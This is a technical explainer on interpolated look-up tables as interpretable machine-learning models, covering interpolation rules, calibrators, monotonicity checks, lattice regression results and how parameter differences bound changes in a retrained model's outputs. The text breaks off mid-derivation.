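# Interpolated look-up tables as an interpretable function class: reading model changes from parameter differences

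## What is an interpolated look-up table?

An interpolated look-up table is a function that stores its outputs at the points of a regular grid and computes outputs between those points as weighted averages of the stored ones. When it is used as a machine learning model, training adjusts the stored numbers to fit a set of examples, and the function then predicts outputs for new inputs. Each stored number is the model's output at one known input, which makes it easier to interpret than the parameters of most other models. A reader can learn almost nothing from a single neural network weight, for example.

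That property suggests a way to find out what changed when somebody retrains a model. In *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues at Google (2016) remarked briefly that anyone with two tables of the same structure can study how the functions differ by studying how the stored numbers differ. They mainly wanted to build flexible models that are guaranteed to be monotonic, meaning that the output never falls (or never rises) as one input grows while the others stay fixed. Their remark is a strong claim, and judging it requires understanding how the table turns its stored numbers into outputs.

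The technique is much older than machine learning. Textbooks used to have tables of sines at the back. A four-figure table gives 0.5000 for 30° and 0.5150 for 31°. To find the sine of 30.4°, a reader went four tenths of the way from the first number to the second and got 0.5060, which is correct to four decimal places.

Colour printing applied the same method in three dimensions. A printer's inks respond irregularly to its red, green and blue signals, so engineers must measure the response. As *Lattice Regression* (Garcia and Gupta, 2009) describes, they print a page of colour patches (918 in the paper's tests), measure each patch with a spectrophotometer, and work backwards to the signals that will produce any desired colour. The software then has to do this conversion for millions of pixels in near real time. A grid of stored answers makes this fast, because the work per pixel does not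 depend on how many patches the engineers measured. The International Color Consortium standardised the approach in a file format, the ICC profile, and ISO's *Image technology colour management* (2025) is the third edition of the matching international standard. Garcia and Gupta contributed a way to learn the stored values directly from the measurements.

### Grid, vertices and cells

Suppose the function has D inputs. Input d has M_d grid values, where M_d is at least two, and we rescale it to run from 0 to M_d − 1. The grid's vertices are the points where every input is a whole number, and the table stores one numerical parameter, θ, at each vertex. Neighbouring vertices enclose a cell, which is a line segment for one input, a square for two, and in general a box with 2^D corners. The table has M_1 × M_2 × … × M_D parameters, so a colour table with three inputs and 17 grid values for each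 has 4,913. Researchers often call the entire object a lattice.

In an analogy from TensorFlow, the Google software project whose Lattice library implements these models, the parameters are poles of different heights standing on a regular grid, with a cloth pulled tight over them. The poles fix the height of the cloth at the vertices, and its shape between them depends on the averaging rule.

Every such rule has the same general form:

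f(x) = θ·φ(x) = θ_1 φ_1(x) + θ_2 φ_2(x) + … 

Here φ(x) is a list of interpolation weights, one for each vertex. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and only the corners of the cell that contains x can have a weight above zero. So the output is a weighted average of the values stored at those corners.

The standard rule is multilinear interpolation. Measure the position of x inside its cell, so that each coordinate x_d runs from 0 at the lower end to 1 at the upper end. Label each corner v with zeros and ones in the same way. The weight of a corner is then a product with one factor per input:

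φ_v(x) = product over d of { x_d if v_d = 1; 1 − x_d if v_d = 0 }

A corner's weight is large if x is close to that corner in every input, and zero if x is at the opposite end in any input.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small table that has three grid values for the first input and two for the second, hence six parameters and two cells. Put 3, 5 and 6 along the bottom row and 6, 8 and 8 along the top. The left cell then has the corner values 3, 5, 6 and 8. Take an input a quarter of the way across this cell and six tenths of the way up, x = (0.25, 0.6). The weights are:

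- bottom left: 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30
- bottom right: 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10
- top left: 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45
- top right: 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15

The output is 0.30 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.45 × 6 + 0.15 × 8 = 5.3. Geometrically, two lines through x, parallel to the sides, cut the square into four rectangles, and each corner's weight is the area of the rectangle diagonally opposite.

If the input moves one unit to the right, to (1.25, 0.6), the same four weights apply to the right cell's corners, 5, 6, 8 and 8, and the output is 6.9. The 3 and the 6 on the far left edge no longer affect the output. Along the edge that the cells share, both cells give weight only to the 5 and the 8, so the function is continuous there. It has a kink at that edge because, at this height, its slope in the first input drops from 2 to 0.4.

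The output is linear in the parameters, so doubling every stored value doubles every output. It need not be linear in the inputs, because the weights contain products such as x_1 x_2. In the right cell, moving from left to right adds 1 to the output along the bottom row and nothing along the top row. The effect of the first input depends on the second, so the output includes an interaction, a part that no sum of single-input effects can reproduce.

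### Simplex interpolation

Multilinear interpolation needs a weight for every corner of the cell, which means eight weights for three inputs and over a million for twenty. It is one of many rules that satisfy the two conditions for this type of interpolation: the weights must sum to 1, and the weighted average of the corner positions must equal x. For D inputs, these conditions give D + 1 equations for 2^D unknown weights, so they don't fully determine the weights when there is more than one input. The multilinear weights are the maximum-entropy solution, roughly the most even spread that the equations allow. Simplex interpolation, which came out of colour management in the 1990s, instead uses only D + 1 corners.

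The recipe is short. Gupta and colleagues use the input [.8 .2 .3] to show how it picks its corners.

1. Sort the coordinates from largest to smallest: 0.8 (first input), 0.3 (third), 0.2 (second).
2. Start at the corner [0 0 0] and switch the inputs to 1 one at a time in that order. The path runs through [1 0 0] and [1 0 1] to [1 1 1], so it visits four corners.
3. Take successive differences as the weights, starting from 1 and finishing with the smallest coordinate: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, then 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and finally 0.2.

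The four weights sum to 1, and averaging the four corners with them gives back [.8 .2 .3]. The multilinear rule treats the same point quite differently:

| Corner | Multilinear weight | Simplex weight |
|---|---|---|
| [0 0 0] | 0.112 | 0.2 |
| [1 0 0] | 0.448 | 0.5 |
| [0 1 0] | 0.028 | 0 |
| [0 0 1] | 0.048 | 0 |
| [1 1 0] | 0.112 | 0 |
| [1 0 1] | 0.192 | 0.1 |
| [0 1 1] | 0.012 | 0 |
| [1 1 1] | 0.048 | 0.2 |

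The sorting step divides the cell into D! simplices, which all share the diagonal from the all-zeros corner to the all-ones corner. For example, it divides a square into two triangles and a cube into six tetrahedra. The function is linear within each simplex.

The two rules agree at the vertices but can give different outputs between them. In the right cell of the small table above, at the point where the multilinear output was 6.9, the simplex weights are 0.4 on the 5, 0.35 on the upper left 8 and 0.25 on the upper right 8, for an output of 6.8. In the left cell both rules give 5.3, because the values there lie on a plane. Identical parameters therefore guarantee identical functions only if both tables also use the same interpolation rule.

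The simplex rule's coarser surface is acceptable because the rule is faster. In Gupta and colleagues' timings, it was already three times faster than the multilinear rule with six inputs. With twenty, it took 750 nanoseconds for one output, against about 12 milliseconds for the multilinear rule. On one matching task, using the simplex rule lowered test accuracy from 81.9% to 81.6%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The simplex rule does have a directional bias, since all the pieces line up along one diagonal, and Gupta and colleagues advise users to orient the inputs so that the output rises along that diagonal. They also cite a colour-management comparison on a finer grid, in which the multilinear rule's average error was about 1% higher than the simplex rule's, but its largest error was only 60% as large. TensorFlow's library supports both rules.

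### Calibrators and missing values

Raw inputs rarely arrive on the grid's scale. Distances come in metres and prices in dollars, and a plain linear rescaling can waste most of the grid on values that hardly matter. So most of these models place a calibrator in front of each input. A calibrator is a learned function of one input, made of straight-line pieces that meet at particular raw values called knots. Gupta and colleagues fix the knots at equally spaced quantiles of the training data, which puts about the same number of examples between each pair of neighbours, and let training choose the output at each inner knot. The outermost knots always map to the two ends of the grid. Between knots κ_j and κ_{j+1}, with calibrator values c_j and c_{j+1}, the output is

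c(x) = c_j + (c_{j+1} − c_j) × (x − κ_j) / (κ_{j+1} − κ_j)

A calibrator is a one-dimensional interpolated table that follows the same rule as the sine table. *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (Narayan and Zhao, 2020) introduces the full table as the extension of a calibrator to many inputs.

One of Google's models predicts whether two business listings refer to the same business, and its learned calibrator for the distance between them is shaped much like a logarithm. If such a calibrator had knots at 0, 100 and 1,000 metres with values 0, 0.6 and 1, a distance of 50 metres would enter the table as 0.3 and one of 550 metres as 0.8, so the first 100 metres would take up more of the scale than the next 900.

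Categories such as countries have no natural place on a scale, so the calibrator assigns each one a learned number. In a toy version of the listing problem, Gupta and colleagues give the country input three grid values, with the United States at 0, Germany at 1 and Canada at 2. The table behaves like three separate classifiers, one at each grid value, and interpolates between them for other countries. For the Netherlands, at 0.9, the classifier at 1 gets nine tenths of the weight and the classifier at 0 gets one tenth. For Argentina, at 1.5, the classifiers at 1 and 2 get equal weight.

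The calibrator can also map missing values to a single number learned in training, which is then interpolated like any other value of that input. A more flexible option is to give missing data its own slice of vertices. If an input has M_d grid values, real data use positions 0 to M_d − 2 and a missing value goes to M_d − 1, where the table holds a separate set of outputs. In an example with a title similarity of 0.5 and no street name, the model averages the two parameters in the missing-street slice with equal weights and returns 0.25.

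The extra slice adds parameters, and it helps only with enough training data. On the full listing task (8,000 training examples), replacing the missing-data vertices with calibrated values lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 80.7%. With the training set cut to 3,000 examples, the simpler method of using calibrated values did better.

### Why two grid values are often enough

A finer grid can approximate any bounded function, but the number of parameters multiplies with each added input. A grid with four values per input has 1,024 parameters for five inputs and over a million for ten. Gupta and colleagues expected to need such grids and were surprised to find that two values per input, one at the low end and one at the high end, were usually enough once the inputs had calibrators.

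A calibrator can stretch and squeeze its input so that the output changes roughly linearly with the calibrated value. The grid then only has to represent interactions between inputs, and a grid with two values per input can already store a separate output for every combination of low and high values. But if the calibrators can only increase, as they do for continuous inputs in Gupta and colleagues' models, a two-value grid cannot represent an input that affects the output when a second input is in the middle of its range but not when it is at either extreme.

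Their clearest evidence that calibrators allow a much smaller table without losing accuracy comes from a model that uses five inputs to score how well an advertisement fits a search query. The researchers chose the grid size by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the training data to test each setting. With calibrators, the best grid had two values per input, and the whole model had 57 parameters and a test accuracy of 78.7%. Without them, the best grid had four values per input, and the model had 1,024 parameters and a test accuracy of 78.4%. The difference in accuracy is within the noise.

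Still, the finding is a rule of thumb from a limited set of problems at one company, and it has exceptions even there. Categorical inputs often benefited from extra grid values. A video-ranking model used three values for each of twelve inputs, without learned calibrators, and so had 531,441 parameters. Image and colour applications, which have only two to four inputs but very irregular functions, need far finer grids.

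### Who uses these models

Outside colour management, the best-documented user is Google. Besides the listing and advertisement models, Gupta and colleagues report on a sixteen-input classifier used to decide whether to show an element on a web page, and on the video-ranking model, trained on 400 million pairs of YouTube videos. Their practical observations come from working with around 50 users on about a dozen problems. Four years later, Narayan and Zhao showed the output surface of another two-input model in use at the company.

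More recently, in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) build a pricing model from many small parts and use one- and two-input tables for effects that should be monotonic. For example, a worse claims record should generally lead to a higher premium. They prefer tables to neural networks for these parts because constraints on the stored values can guarantee the direction of the effect, and because a reader can interpret the parameters directly instead of relying on a plot.

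The main public implementation, TensorFlow Lattice, looks dormant. The version on PyPI's *tensorflow lattice* page, 2.1.1, dates from July 2024, and TensorFlow's *Releases* page lists only bug fixes for it. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, showed no newer code at its last check in October 2025, although Google had not formally archived the project. In March 2026 Kuppala and Witcher announced in *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* that future work on TensorFlow would be limited to security and bug fixes, updates for compatibility with other software, and the review of outside contributions. They did not list Lattice among the companion libraries that would also get this support. A separate library, PyTorch Lattice, provides the same two types of calibrator for PyTorch.

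## In what sense is each parameter an output of the model?

Gupta and colleagues argue that a table is interpretable because its parameters are examples of the function's output, regularly spaced over its inputs, and are therefore "semantically meaningful". At a vertex, all the interpolation weight falls on one parameter, so the output at that known input equals the parameter. This much is arithmetic. How much the parameter means to a reader is a harder question, because a model's output can be clear and still be wrong.

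### What happens at a vertex

If x is on a corner, every factor in that corner's multilinear weight is 1. Any other corner differs from x in at least one input, so its weight has a factor of 0. The simplex rule gives the same result. At [1 0 1] the sorted coordinates are 1, 1 and 0, so the successive differences are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and [1 0 1] gets the weight of 1.

When x is a vertex, any rule of this type must put all the weight on that vertex, because the weights cannot be negative and the weighted average of the corner positions must equal x. If the vertex has the value 0 in some input, any weight on a corner with the value 1 there would push the average above 0. Similarly, if the vertex has the value 1, any weight on a corner with the value 0 would pull the average below 1.

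But a parameter is an output only if some input lands exactly on its vertex. Luxen (2026), in *Implementation Note 2*, describes a common shortcut in printer software that breaks this condition. Each colour channel runs from 0 to 255, and the table has 17 vertices per channel. The shortcut uses the upper four bits of the channel value to choose the cell and the lower four to set the position inside it, in sixteenths. The value 255 therefore lands fifteen sixteenths of the way across the last cell instead of at its end. White has 255 in all three channels, so a sixteenth of its weight falls on a neighbouring grey vertex, and in Luxen's test the printer puts 0.39% black ink on paper that should be bare. The table holds the right value for white, but no input can retrieve it. Something similar can happen with categories. In the toy listing model, Germany sits exactly at grid value 1. If training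 had put it at 0.95, the parameters at 1 would not be outputs for any country.

The reader also has to know which output the parameter equals. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) uses one-input tables to estimate reliability from a confidence score. The parameters are on the logit scale, and the model passes the interpolated value t through 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so a parameter of 2 gives an estimated reliability of 0.88.

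Gupta and colleagues train ranking models on pairs of examples, and the training error depends only on the difference between the two outputs. Because the weights for any input sum to 1, adding 10 to every parameter adds 10 to every output and leaves every difference unchanged. Each parameter is still an output, but its level is arbitrary, and only comparisons between parameters are meaningful.

### The same function as a polynomial

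It helps to compare the table with another way of writing the same function. On a single cell with two inputs, x and y, multilinear interpolation always produces a function of the form

f(x, y) = a0 + a1 x + a2 y + a3 xy

Write θ10 for the parameter at x = 1, y = 0, and label the other corners in the same way. Expanding the interpolation formula gives

- a0 = θ00
- a1 = θ10 − θ00
- a2 = θ01 − θ00
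- a3 = θ11 − θ10 − θ01 + θ00

This linear map is reversible, with θ10 = a0 + a1, θ01 = a0 + a2, and θ11 equal to the sum of all four coefficients. Both forms have four numbers and describe the same functions, but they differ in what a reader can see without doing arithmetic. For the right cell of the small table used earlier, with 5 and 6 along the bottom and 8 and 8 along the top, the polynomial is 5 + x + 3y − xy.

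| Quantity | From the table | From the polynomial | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the top right corner | θ11 | a0 + a1 + a2 + a3 | 8 |
| Effect of x along the bottom | θ10 − θ00 | a1 | 1 |
| Effect of x along the top | θ11 − θ01 | a1 + a3 | 0 |
| Interaction | θ11 − θ10 − θ01 + θ00 | a3 | −1 |

So the polynomial's coefficients have meanings too. It is easier to tell from a3 than from the four stored values whether two inputs interact. For example, a3 is zero in the left cell, where the values are 3, 5, 6 and 8, but this is not obvious from the table.

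The table's advantage is that its numbers don't depend on the choice of origin. The coefficient a1 is the effect of x when y is 0. If we measure y down from the top of the cell instead, the same function becomes 8 − 3y + xy, and a1 drops from 1 to 0. The table would hold the same four numbers, with the rows swapped.

The trade-off grows with the number of inputs. With ten inputs and two grid values each, the table and the polynomial each have 1,024 parameters. The output when every input is at its high value is one parameter in the table but the sum of all 1,024 coefficients in the polynomial. The interaction among all ten inputs is one coefficient in the polynomial but an alternating sum of all 1,024 parameters in the table.

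### Why cubic interpolation is different

Gupta and colleagues concede that smoother interpolation rules can be slightly more accurate, but they reject these rules partly because a parameter would no longer have an interpretable local effect. Under some of these rules, but not all, a parameter would also stop being an output of the model.

The popular cubic B-spline spreads each stored number over its surroundings with a smooth, bell-shaped weight. Its output at a grid point is only 2/3 of that point's own number, plus 1/6 of each neighbour's. *A first look at basis expansions*, a set of lecture notes from Georgia Tech, has an example with the values 2, 3, 1 and −1 at four successive points. With linear interpolation, those values are also the coefficients. If a cubic B-spline used them as coefficients, its output at the second point would be (2 + 4 × 3 + 1)/6 = 2.5 instead of 3. Software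 can solve for other coefficients that restore the right outputs, but those coefficients aren't outputs. The same curve can also be rewritten in terms of its outputs at the grid points. Thévenaz, Blu and Unser show in *Image Interpolation and Resampling*, a survey of methods for medical images, that each output then affects the entire curve, in waves that die away with distance.

Another cubic rule, named after Keys, does give each stored value a weight of 1 at its own grid point and 0 at every other. Its parameters are therefore outputs, as in a table with linear interpolation. But each value affects two cells on either side instead of one, and some weights are negative. Halfway between two grid points, in the version with the best accuracy, the weights on the four nearest points are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. If those points hold 0, 0, 0 and 1, the output halfway between the second and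 third is −0.0625, so the function dips even though the stored values never fall.

A parameter that equals the output at one point is therefore a good guide to the function around that point only if the interpolation weights are non-negative and apply only to the corners of the cell containing the input. Every output then lies between the smallest and largest values at the corners of its cell, so the table's highest and lowest outputs are its highest and lowest parameters.

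### Reading monotonicity from the parameters

Monotonicity is a more useful property of this kind. Gupta and colleagues prove that a table's output never decreases as input d increases if and only if no parameter is smaller than its neighbour one step lower in d.

One direction of the proof is immediate. Two neighbouring vertices differ only in input d, and the model's output at each vertex equals that vertex's parameter. If the vertex with the larger d has the smaller parameter, the function decreases as d increases from one vertex to the other.

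For the other direction, take one cell and group its corners into pairs that differ only in input d. The two weights in a pair share every factor except the one for d. Call the shared product α, and the two parameters θ_low and θ_high. The pair then contributes α × [(1 − x_d) θ_low + x_d θ_high] to the output. Adding up the pairs and differentiating with respect to x_d gives

slope in d = sum over pairs of α × (θ_high − θ_low)

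The α values are non-negative and sum to 1, so the slope is a weighted average of the differences along the cell's parallel edges. If none of those differences is negative, the slope cannot be negative anywhere in the cell. Since the function is continuous across cells, the result extends to the full grid. In the right cell above, the differences are 1 along the bottom and 0 along the top, so at a height of 0.6 the slope is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

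The same test works for simplex interpolation because each simplex has exactly one edge parallel to input d, and the slope with respect to d inside that simplex equals the difference along that edge.

Gupta and colleagues give an example of a cell that fails the test. Its corner values are 0 and 1 along the bottom and 0.4 and 0.4 along the top. Neither row decreases from left to right, so the function is monotonic in the first input. The left side rises from 0 at the bottom to 0.4 at the top, but the right side falls from 1 to 0.4, so the function is not monotonic in the second input.

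If all D inputs are monotonic and each has two grid values, there are D × 2^(D−1) such comparisons. That is 80 for five inputs and 524,288 for sixteen, which is too many for a person to check but easy for a computer. Few other flexible models offer such a simple check. Checking a deep decision tree requires comparing all pairs of leaves, and checking a general polynomial requires finding out whether its derivative ever changes sign. Even for the polynomial on a single cell, requiring all coefficients to be non-negative would guarantee monotonicity but wrongly exclude 5 + x + 3y − xy, which never decreases in either input on this cell.

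Because the conditions are linear inequalities, training can impose them directly. Laub and colleagues point out that penalising violations instead does not guarantee that the conditions hold, because other terms in the training objective can outweigh the penalty. In the 2026 reranking method, training adjusts a starting value and a series of non-negative increments, and the table's values are their running totals, so they never decrease. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) uses the same condition to forecast cumulative distribution functions, which by definition cannot decrease.

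Some definitions of interpretability do not require readable parameters. Laub and colleagues require that people can understand how each input affects the price, but they explicitly do not require every parameter to have a meaning. A neural network with one input meets their definition, because a plot shows everything it does.

### An output of the model is not a fact about the world

If a parameter in a pricing table is 640, the model must output a price of 640 at that vertex. Judging whether 640 is a sensible price for such a customer requires empirical evidence, which the argument so far does not provide.

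In the philosophy of science, *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) calls a model "elementwise representational" if all its variables, relations and parameters stand for something in the phenomenon, and holds that machine learning models generally are not. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) similarly argues that nobody is yet justified in reading the parameters of deep networks as explanations of the world. Interpolated tables fall somewhere in between, because each parameter stands for something definite, but that something is a piece of the model's behaviour rather than a part of the phenomenon.

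In the oldest tables, somebody computed a value such as the sine of 30° and printed it, so the entry is both the table's output and the true value. Luxen's printer table works the same way. The software evaluates a known function at each vertex and stores the result, with a rounding error of at most 0.00076% ink. Almost all the error arises between the vertices. It is at most (3/8) M h² there, where h is the cell width and M is the function's greatest curvature inside the cell, so halving the cell width cuts the error to about a quarter. With 17 vertices per channel, the average error in Luxen's tests was 0.08% ink, excluding the darkest colours, where the test function jumps.

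A table that learns its values from data is different, partly because of noise and partly because of how the values are fitted. Lattice regression, which Garcia and Gupta introduced, chooses the parameters so that the interpolated outputs fit the training examples. Before that, engineers usually fitted some other model and sampled it at the vertices, which did not account for the errors that interpolation would later add.

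For example, suppose the true function is x² between 0 and 1, and the table has just two vertices, one at each end. Sampling stores the true values, 0 and 1. The interpolated line then lies above the curve everywhere in between, with a mean squared error of 1/30. With unlimited, noise-free data spread evenly over the interval, least squares instead stores −1/6 and 5/6, which lowers the whole line by 1/6 and reduces the mean squared error to 1/180. But neither parameter is now the true value of x² at its vertex, and the one at x = 0 is negative, which x² never is.

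### The training objective

With n training examples (x_i, y_i) and m vertices, Garcia and Gupta choose the parameters that minimise the sum of three terms:

- the average squared error after interpolation, (1/n) × sum over i of (θ·φ(x_i) − y_i)²
- α times the average squared difference between neighbouring parameters
- γ/m times the sum over vertices v of (θ_v − g(v))²

The last two terms are regularisers, penalties that favour some tables over others regardless of how well they fit the examples. They are needed because, without plenty of data, many sets of parameters fit equally well. The smoothness term, the graph Laplacian, favours flat tables. On its own it does not continue a trend beyond the cells that contain data, so Garcia and Gupta add a global bias, which draws every parameter towards a function g fitted to the same data by another method. They choose the strengths of the two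 penalties, α and γ, by cross-validation.

Every term is quadratic in θ, so the best parameters are the solution of one system of linear equations:

(WWᵀ/n + αL + γI/m) θ = Wy/n + γg/m

Here W holds the interpolation weights, with one column per example, L is the matrix form of the smoothness penalty, and I is the identity matrix. On 2009 hardware, Garcia and Gupta could solve this for about 10,000 vertices in under 20 seconds, but not for 100,000.

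If a vertex has no weight in any training example, its row of W contains only zeros, so only the penalties remain in its equation. The solution is the average of the neighbouring parameters if γ is zero, g(v) if α is zero, and a blend of the two otherwise. In every case the parameter is still the model's output at that vertex, but no training example there or in any adjoining cell supports it.

Other penalties would fill the gap differently. Gupta and colleagues compare the Laplacian with two alternatives that favour straighter functions. Take their six-parameter table again, with 3, 5 and 6 along the bottom row and 6 and 8 at the start of the top row. Suppose that the data fix these five values and leave the top right corner open. Each penalty on its own then gives a different answer:

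| Penalty | What it discourages | Value at the open corner |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | differences between neighbours | 7 |
| Torsion | different slopes on opposite sides of a cell | 9 |
| Hessian | changes of slope from one cell to the next | 10 |

The Laplacian penalty gives 7, the average of the neighbours, 8 and 6. The torsion penalty, which Gupta and colleagues proposed, gives 9, because the bottom edge of that cell rises by 1 and the penalty adds the same rise to the 8. In the polynomial form, this penalty equals twice the square of a3, so it discourages interactions. The Hessian penalty gives 10 by continuing the top row in a straight line from 6 and 8. All three values would look equally authoritative in print, and a reader could not tell from the table alone that somebody's choice of penalty had produced them.

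### How well the method worked

Garcia and Gupta compared their method, lattice regression, with Gaussian process regression, a flexible standard method that predicts from similarities between examples. They used the Gaussian process directly, with no table, and also in the traditional way, by evaluating it at the table's vertices. They tested lattice regression with the Gaussian process as its global bias, with a very coarse multilinear fit as the bias, and with no bias.

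The first experiments used 100 randomly generated smooth functions of two inputs and 100 of three, scaled to run from 0 to 100. Varying the number of training points (50 or 1,000) and the grid (5, 9 or 17 vertices per input) made twelve experiments. Lattice regression with the Gaussian process as its bias beat the sampled Gaussian process in all twelve, and narrowly beat the direct Gaussian process in three. The tests were fairly easy in one respect, because each function was a sum of one-input curves, with no interactions.

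The second test used rainfall at 467 Swiss sites, 100 for training and 367 for testing. Lattice regression with the Gaussian process bias had a lower overall error than the sampled Gaussian process on all five grids, but on four of them the difference in individual errors was not statistically significant. The wettest test site had a rainfall of 517. The direct Gaussian process predicted values as high as 552, while lattice regression stayed below 522. Garcia and Gupta suggest that interpolation restrained the more extreme predictions.

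The finest rainfall grid had 65 vertices in each direction, or 4,225 parameters. Each training site gives weight to at most four vertices, so the 100 sites together gave weight to at most 400. At least nine in ten parameters therefore got their values from the penalties, which spread the influence of the measured sites across the map. Even so, on the three finest grids, lattice regression predicted either better than the direct Gaussian process or not significantly worse. But most individual parameters in this table are smoothed estimates rather than rainfall measurements.

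The printer tests gave the strongest results. Garcia and Gupta trained on the 918 printed patches and then tried to reproduce 918 new colours on a laser printer and an inkjet. They measured each error as a distance in a colour space designed to match human perception.

| Method | Laser, mean error | Inkjet, mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, no table | 4.54 | 2.79 |
| Gaussian process sampled at the vertices | 4.54 | 2.76 |
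| Lattice regression, Gaussian process bias | 4.31 | 2.53 |
| Lattice regression, coarse multilinear bias | 4.14 | 2.34 |
| Lattice regression, no bias | 4.08 | 2.07 |

Without a bias term, lattice regression had a mean error 25% lower than the sampled Gaussian process on the inkjet and about 10% lower on the laser printer, but its largest error on the laser printer was higher, at 17.45 compared with 15.95. Garcia and Gupta had expected the more accurate bias function to help more, but it gave a higher mean error than the less accurate one on both printers. The differences between the three versions were not significant on the laser printer.

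All of these experiments measure the accuracy of interpolated outputs, mostly in regions with training data nearby. Garcia and Gupta acknowledge that they did not directly test extrapolation, since their test points came mainly from the interior of the training data. Their results are good evidence that interpolating between jointly chosen parameters gives accurate predictions, but they provide little evidence on whether a parameter at the edge of the grid, far from any training example, is close to the truth.

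## What does the difference between two tables say about the two models?

Gupta and colleagues discuss comparing tables in only two sentences. In the second, they suggest that seeing which parameters moved, and how far, can show what retraining on extra examples did to a model. They report no experiment on this. Their case studies compare many models, but by accuracy, speed or user engagement. Near the end of the paper, they report that people who wanted to know how two similar models differed rarely looked at parameter differences unless the models were tiny. These users preferred to look at examples that the two models scored differently.

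A short proof shows exactly how the parameter differences determine the change in every output. But how much a person can learn from those differences depends on where the inputs fall and how the model's outputs are used.

### The change is itself a table

Let θ_old and θ_new be the parameters before and after retraining, and let Δθ be the new value minus the old one at each vertex. If the two tables have the same structure and use the same interpolation rule, an input x has the same interpolation weights φ(x) in both. Then

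f_new(x) − f_old(x) = θ_new·φ(x) − θ_old·φ(x) = Δθ·φ(x)

The right-hand side is the formula for an interpolated look-up table with Δθ stored at its vertices, so everything that holds for a table also holds for the change between two tables. For example, if Δθ is zero at every corner of a cell, no output in that cell has changed. If Δθ never decreases from one vertex to the next along an input, neither does the change in the output.

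Conversely, if two such tables give the same output everywhere, their parameters must be equal, because each parameter is an output. A nonzero Δθ therefore always means the function has changed. In a neural network, by contrast, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes many weights but leaves every output unchanged.

Engine designers were already storing changes as tables before 2016. In *Model Based Engine Map Adaptation Using EKF*, Höckerdal, Frisk and Eriksson corrected a truck's air-flow sensor with a table of twelve values, each giving the sensor's percentage error at one rate of flow. They learned the values while the engine ran, but could learn only the two on either side of the current flow at any moment. In a simulation with a known sensor error, the learned table converged to the true one once the engine had covered its operating range. Their table stores a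 proportional error instead of a difference, but it also describes how one function departs from another.

### How far a prediction can move

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the change at any input is a weighted average of the Δθ values around it. It follows that

|f_new(x) − f_old(x)| ≤ sum over v of φ_v(x) |Δθ_v| ≤ largest |Δθ|

No prediction can change by more than the largest parameter difference Δθ in absolute value. The prediction at the vertex with that difference changes by exactly this amount, because all the interpolation weight is on that vertex. The signed differences are more informative, since they show that every change in output lies between the smallest and largest Δθ. The same bounds hold within each cell, using only the differences at its corners.

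In a ranking model, only the gap between two outputs matters. The relevant measure of change is therefore the largest Δθ minus the smallest, because no gap can change by more than that.

Many classifiers pass the table's output t through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), to get a probability. The slope of this function is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. Therefore

|p_new(x) − p_old(x)| ≤ ¼ × largest |Δθ|

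So if the largest difference is 0.8, no probability can change by more than 0.2. The probability rises by 0.197, almost the limit, when t goes from −0.4 to 0.4, but by only 0.026 when t goes from 3 to 3.8.

The largest change in probability, however, need not occur at a vertex. Suppose a table has one input and two vertices, and its parameters go from −4 and 4 to −2 and 6. The probability rises by 0.10 at the first vertex and by 0.02 at the second. Three eighths of the way from the first to the second, t goes from −1 to 1 and the probability rises by 0.46. Someone who compared only the probabilities at the vertices would miss this larger rise. The bound of a quarter gives 0.5 here, so checking it would show that a larger change was possible.

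### A worked example

Take a small table for the problem of matching business listings. The input x is the similarity of the titles and y is the similarity of the street names, both already scaled to run from 0 to 1. Retraining changes two of the four parameters:

| Corner (x, y) | Old | New | Δθ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
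| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

We can read some of the change directly from the difference between the tables. The new model gives a higher score to listings with the same title on different streets, and a slightly lower one to listings that match on both. No score rises by more than 0.2 or falls by more than 0.1. Scores are unchanged where the titles have nothing in common.

For the points in between, multilinear interpolation of the last column gives

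change at (x, y) = 0.2 × x(1 − y) − 0.1 × xy = x(0.2 − 0.3y)

At the centre of the square, the change is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. At (0.9, 0.2), it is 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126. The change is zero along the line y = 2/3, where the rise at one corner offsets the fall at the other. Scores rise below that line and fall above it.

The interaction has also changed, from 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.3 to 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0. In the old model, going from different titles to identical ones added 0.3 to the score if the streets differed and 0.6 if they matched. In the new model, it adds 0.5 in both cases, so the function is 0.1 + 0.5x + 0.2y, a sum of separate effects. The loss of the interaction is probably the most important change in this retraining, but it is easy to overlook in the list of four differences because we have to combine them to see it, as −0.1 − 0.2 − 0 + 0 = −0.3.

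The same four differences can also imply changes in opposite directions at the same input, depending on the interpolation rule. If both models used simplex interpolation, the score at the centre would be the average of the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it would fall by 0.05 instead of rising by 0.025.

Users who prefer to look at examples can also use the identity to trace a surprising new score to particular parameters. For a listing pair at (0.9, 0.2), the corner (1, 0) has a weight of 0.72 and contributes 0.144 to the change in score, while (1, 1) has a weight of 0.18 and contributes −0.018. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.126.

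### Weighting the differences by where inputs fall

Inputs fall near some vertices more often than others, which a list of parameter differences doesn't show. The simplest way to account for this is to average the change in output over the inputs the model receives. Since Δθ is the same for every input, the mean change is Δθ·E[φ(x)], where E is the average over inputs. Each entry of E[φ(x)] is a vertex's average interpolation weight, and these averages sum to 1.

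Rises and falls can cancel in this average, so it's usually better to square the change first:

E[(Δθ·φ(x))²] = Δθᵀ E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ] Δθ

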